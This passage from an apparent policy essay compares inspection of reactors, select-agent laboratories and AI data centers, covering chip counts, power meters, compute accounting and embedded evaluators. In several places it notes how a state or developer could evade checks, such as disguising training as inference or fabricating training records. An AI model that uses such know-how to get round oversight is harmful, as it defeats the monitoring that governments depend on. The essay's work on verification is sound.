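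A laboratory with serious problems can agree to a correction plan, which the program monitors. A laboratory that declines has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. A suspended laboratory must stop working with select agents but may keep them in secure storage, according to *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. The program can also refer a laboratory to investigators who can seek fines. In 2024 the program made one referral, for failures in inventory and record keeping, and did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

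The program also reported 14 security matters to the FBI that year, nine of which were losses of an agent. One laboratory later found the missing agent. The program attributed the other eight losses to poor records, such as a scientist using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. That is the most likely explanation, but a stolen vial would leave the same gap in the records. Two other cases involved agents that were found outside the registered rooms or were missing from the inventory.

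### Why counting vials proves less than weighing uranium

Nobody can turn a gram of uranium into a kilogram, so a nuclear plant's accounts have to balance. Organisms can multiply, so a scientist could take a drop from a vial, put the vial back and grow a new stock elsewhere, and the next inspector would still find the right number of vials. With unlimited food, a bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. Toxins don't multiply, so an inspector learns more from measuring their quantity.

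In 2010 the FBI concluded that the anthrax spores mailed to American journalists and senators in 2001 came from a flask at an Army laboratory. A scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove the link. If the FBI was right, someone with authorized access had grown the spores from a small sample, and a count of flasks would not have revealed this. Inspectors can still use inventories to find careless laboratories and establish who had access to an agent.

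The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Its members negotiated for years over a protocol to add one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch violators and would expose commercial and defense secrets. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

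### Counting chips

Chips, like uranium and unlike bacteria, can't be grown inside a facility, so an inspector can count the chips in the racks and compare them with a registry of serial numbers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate both the registry and the count as highly feasible within a year. They propose that owners update the registry whenever a chip changes hands. Compiling the initial registry would be the hardest part, because millions of chips are already in use and no government has a complete list.

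Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 500 of them, or 5 percent. If inspectors check the serial numbers of 59 randomly chosen chips, the chance that all 59 are in place is 0.95^59, or about 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that chips are missing. If the operator had moved only 100 chips, inspectors would have to check about 300 for the same chance. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, because an operator who knew it in advance could make sure those chips were there.

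*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes similar checks for American chips abroad. Inspectors would compare serial numbers and inventory records with what the owner reported to the Commerce Department. They would also examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works, since an empty server with a genuine label could pass a quick look. In one case the paper mentions, a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends checking the credentials of everyone who represents the company against a list submitted in advance.

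A correct chip count would be out of date as soon as any chips left the facility. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras that watch the chips and joint monitoring of the doors through which equipment enters and leaves. They estimated in 2024 that the door monitoring could be ready in less than two years. Most data centers already have fences and cameras, but foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own.

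Checking a sample from the registry can reveal that declared chips are missing, but not that a site has undeclared chips. Finding those would require inspectors to search the whole building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests borrowing the IAEA's design checks. Inspectors would visit during construction, when cables and pipes are still visible, and compare the finished building with the plans. In an existing building, they could follow the power lines and cooling pipes to see whether any led to an undeclared room.

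### Trusted meters and workload records

A power meter inside the building can help check the chip count. By the figures given earlier, 10,000 H100s need about 14.5 MW, including their share of the servers and network. If a meter on the computing equipment showed a steady 20 MW, the extra 5.5 MW could power about 3,800 more H100s. The operator might have an innocent explanation, such as a hall of ordinary servers, which an inspector could ask to see.

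The inspectors have to trust the meter's readings, and the operator has to trust that the meter isn't a listening device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the meters to check for hidden parts. Tamper-evident cases would show whether anyone had opened a meter between visits.

To learn what the chips have computed, inspectors would need a log of each job, with the chips it used and the hours it took. Researchers call this compute accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors could confirm what the chips did for 90 percent of that time, about 2.2 million chip-hours would remain unexplained. At 40 percent utilization, those hours would allow a training run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. At a site ten times as large, the same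 10 percent would allow a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, so inspectors would need to account for a larger share of chip time at larger sites.

### What inspectors could do now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable today, though it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also describes a scale of four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. The researchers who proposed the scale say this level isn't feasible yet. Governments could therefore start counting chips fairly soon, but they couldn't yet be confident of catching a determined state that hid what its chips computed.

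Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious about what visits can achieve alone. They treat cameras, design checks and searches for undeclared clusters as supplements, because each covers only part of the problem or can be evaded. Of the methods that could cover the whole problem, they consider whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence the closest to ready. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a similar secret project would involve many people who might talk. But governments might use a smaller, carefully chosen group, and AI systems are taking over more of the work.

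Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could answer text requests, but it couldn't exchange results quickly enough to take part in an ordinary large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them by camera, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart believe this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and consider it one of the best options if a government needed verification soon.

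The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes such limits, along with on-site inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The limits would also slow legitimate services that move a lot of data, such as video generation. They would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication, as in DiLoCo.

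### Methods that still need development

The most direct way to check a log is to repeat some of the work. An inspector would pick a few intervals of a training run at random, start from the developer's saved copy of the model at the beginning of each one, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the result came close to the next saved copy, the developer had probably done that part as claimed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that a developer might fabricate records that pass this test, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this.

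The developer won't want inspectors to take away its code and model, so the two sides would need a computer cluster they both trust. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, and the developer's side would control everything that left the room. Ideally, the cluster would report only whether the declared work was genuine. No such cluster appears to exist, and it would be difficult to build one that rival governments both trust.

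Another proposal is to attach network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data moving between chips. Analysts would check whether the traffic matched the declared work. To record all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Taps farther from the chips would be easier to install but miss more of the traffic.

Power readings could also help inspectors recognize work they had already checked. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector review the code once while recording the chips' power draw, then compare later readings with that baseline. They consider the method easy to fool without access to the code, because a government could make training look like inference if it accepted a 20 percent slowdown. Tests on disguised training have had mixed results (see the earlier section on power draw).

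Some proposals would put the inspector's tools next to or inside the chip. One would enclose the chip and a small secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple version that reports the chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Security features already built into AI chips might serve some of the same purposes, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a government. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

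### Inspecting a developer instead of a building

All the methods above start from a particular building, but a developer may train on rented chips in several countries. An inspector at one site could confirm that a customer used 50,000 chips for a month but might not learn which model it trained or how dangerous that model was. Someone inside the developer could learn both, even if the chips were on another continent.

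Two AI companies gave outsiders that kind of access in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

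Like the NRC's resident inspectors, these evaluators can follow a company's work over time. But unlike the inspectors, who have a legal right to be at the plant, the evaluators need the company's consent, which it could presumably withdraw. They also can't find a secret project at a company that has never invited them.

Inspectors could check the results of the two kinds of inspection against each other. A developer's internal records would show how many chip-hours each training run used and where. An inspector at the data center could compare those totals with the site's chip count and meter readings. To hide a large run, a developer would then have to leave it out of its own records and also get the data center's operator to falsify the site's accounts.

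### Objections to entry

Companies' most obvious worry is that inspectors will steal trade secrets, and a model is unusually easy to steal because even one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. At nuclear sites, which also hold secrets, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors throughout, and the Additional Protocol allows the state to restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still do their job. Data center operators could likewise escort inspectors and bar them from bringing electronics into the halls. These precautions would be enough for counting chips, but checking code and models would be riskier, which is why so many proposals depend on a trusted cluster.

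Governments also have reason to worry that inspectors will spy. In 1999 American officials told reporters that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An inspector secretly working for a rival could do even more damage at an AI company, because a stolen model is ready to use. States would probably insist on approving individual inspectors, as they can under IAEA rules.

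Governments may also object that foreign inspectors infringe their sovereignty, but the superpowers accepted such inspectors during the Cold War. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a privately owned rocket motor factory in Utah, and Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. Both missions lasted until 2001. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues also cite American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without federal inspectors on site.

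IAEA practice is a weaker precedent for the United States and China, the countries that matter most in AI. Both are among the five states that the nonproliferation treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, and they decide which of their civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. They would have to accept more under an AI agreement than they do under nuclear safeguards. The missile treaty is a better model because both sides gave up the same amount of secrecy.

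Inspectors would cost relatively little at the largest sites. Four full-time inspectors at each of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covered in late 2026 would total 384 people and cost about $115 million a year, assuming $300,000 each including travel and support. By comparison, Anthropic alone agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for chips in Memphis. Inspections would become much more expensive if the law covered thousands of small sites or required a sensor on every chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into fewer buildings, since a company can own chips in a building that someone else secures.

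The hardest objection to answer from nuclear practice is that inspectors can question a reactor's operators in its control room, but a data center's users are elsewhere. The IAEA relies on each state to keep accounts of its nuclear material, and an AI agreement could similarly require governments and cloud companies to keep records of large customers. Those records could identify a customer, but a customer might use a front company or misstate its purpose. Inspectors would then have to question the developer or check the computing work itself.

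### Reactors, laboratories and data centers compared

The table compares American rules for the three kinds of facility and adds international nuclear safeguards where they matter.

| | Power reactor | High-containment laboratory | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government licenses | Building and operating a plant at a particular site | Possession of listed agents in particular rooms | No AI activity, though the site needs ordinary permits and chip exports may need a licence |
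| Siting test | Radiation dose to neighbors after an accident, earthquakes, emergency plans | No general rule, but environmental review of federal projects | Zoning, noise, water and exhaust |
| Outside signature | Containment building, turbine hall and cooling system | Almost none | Cooling equipment, generators, substation and power demand, all weaker below about 10 MW |
| Inspection | NRC inspectors on site all year, and IAEA checks of material in states under safeguards | Typically at least every three years for select agents, with extra visits in between | No routine AI inspections, but proposals for chip counts, trusted meters and workload checks |
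| Main blind spot | Undeclared sites, and declared material after inspectors lose access | Private work with unlisted organisms, and new stocks grown from a small sample | What the chips compute and for whom |
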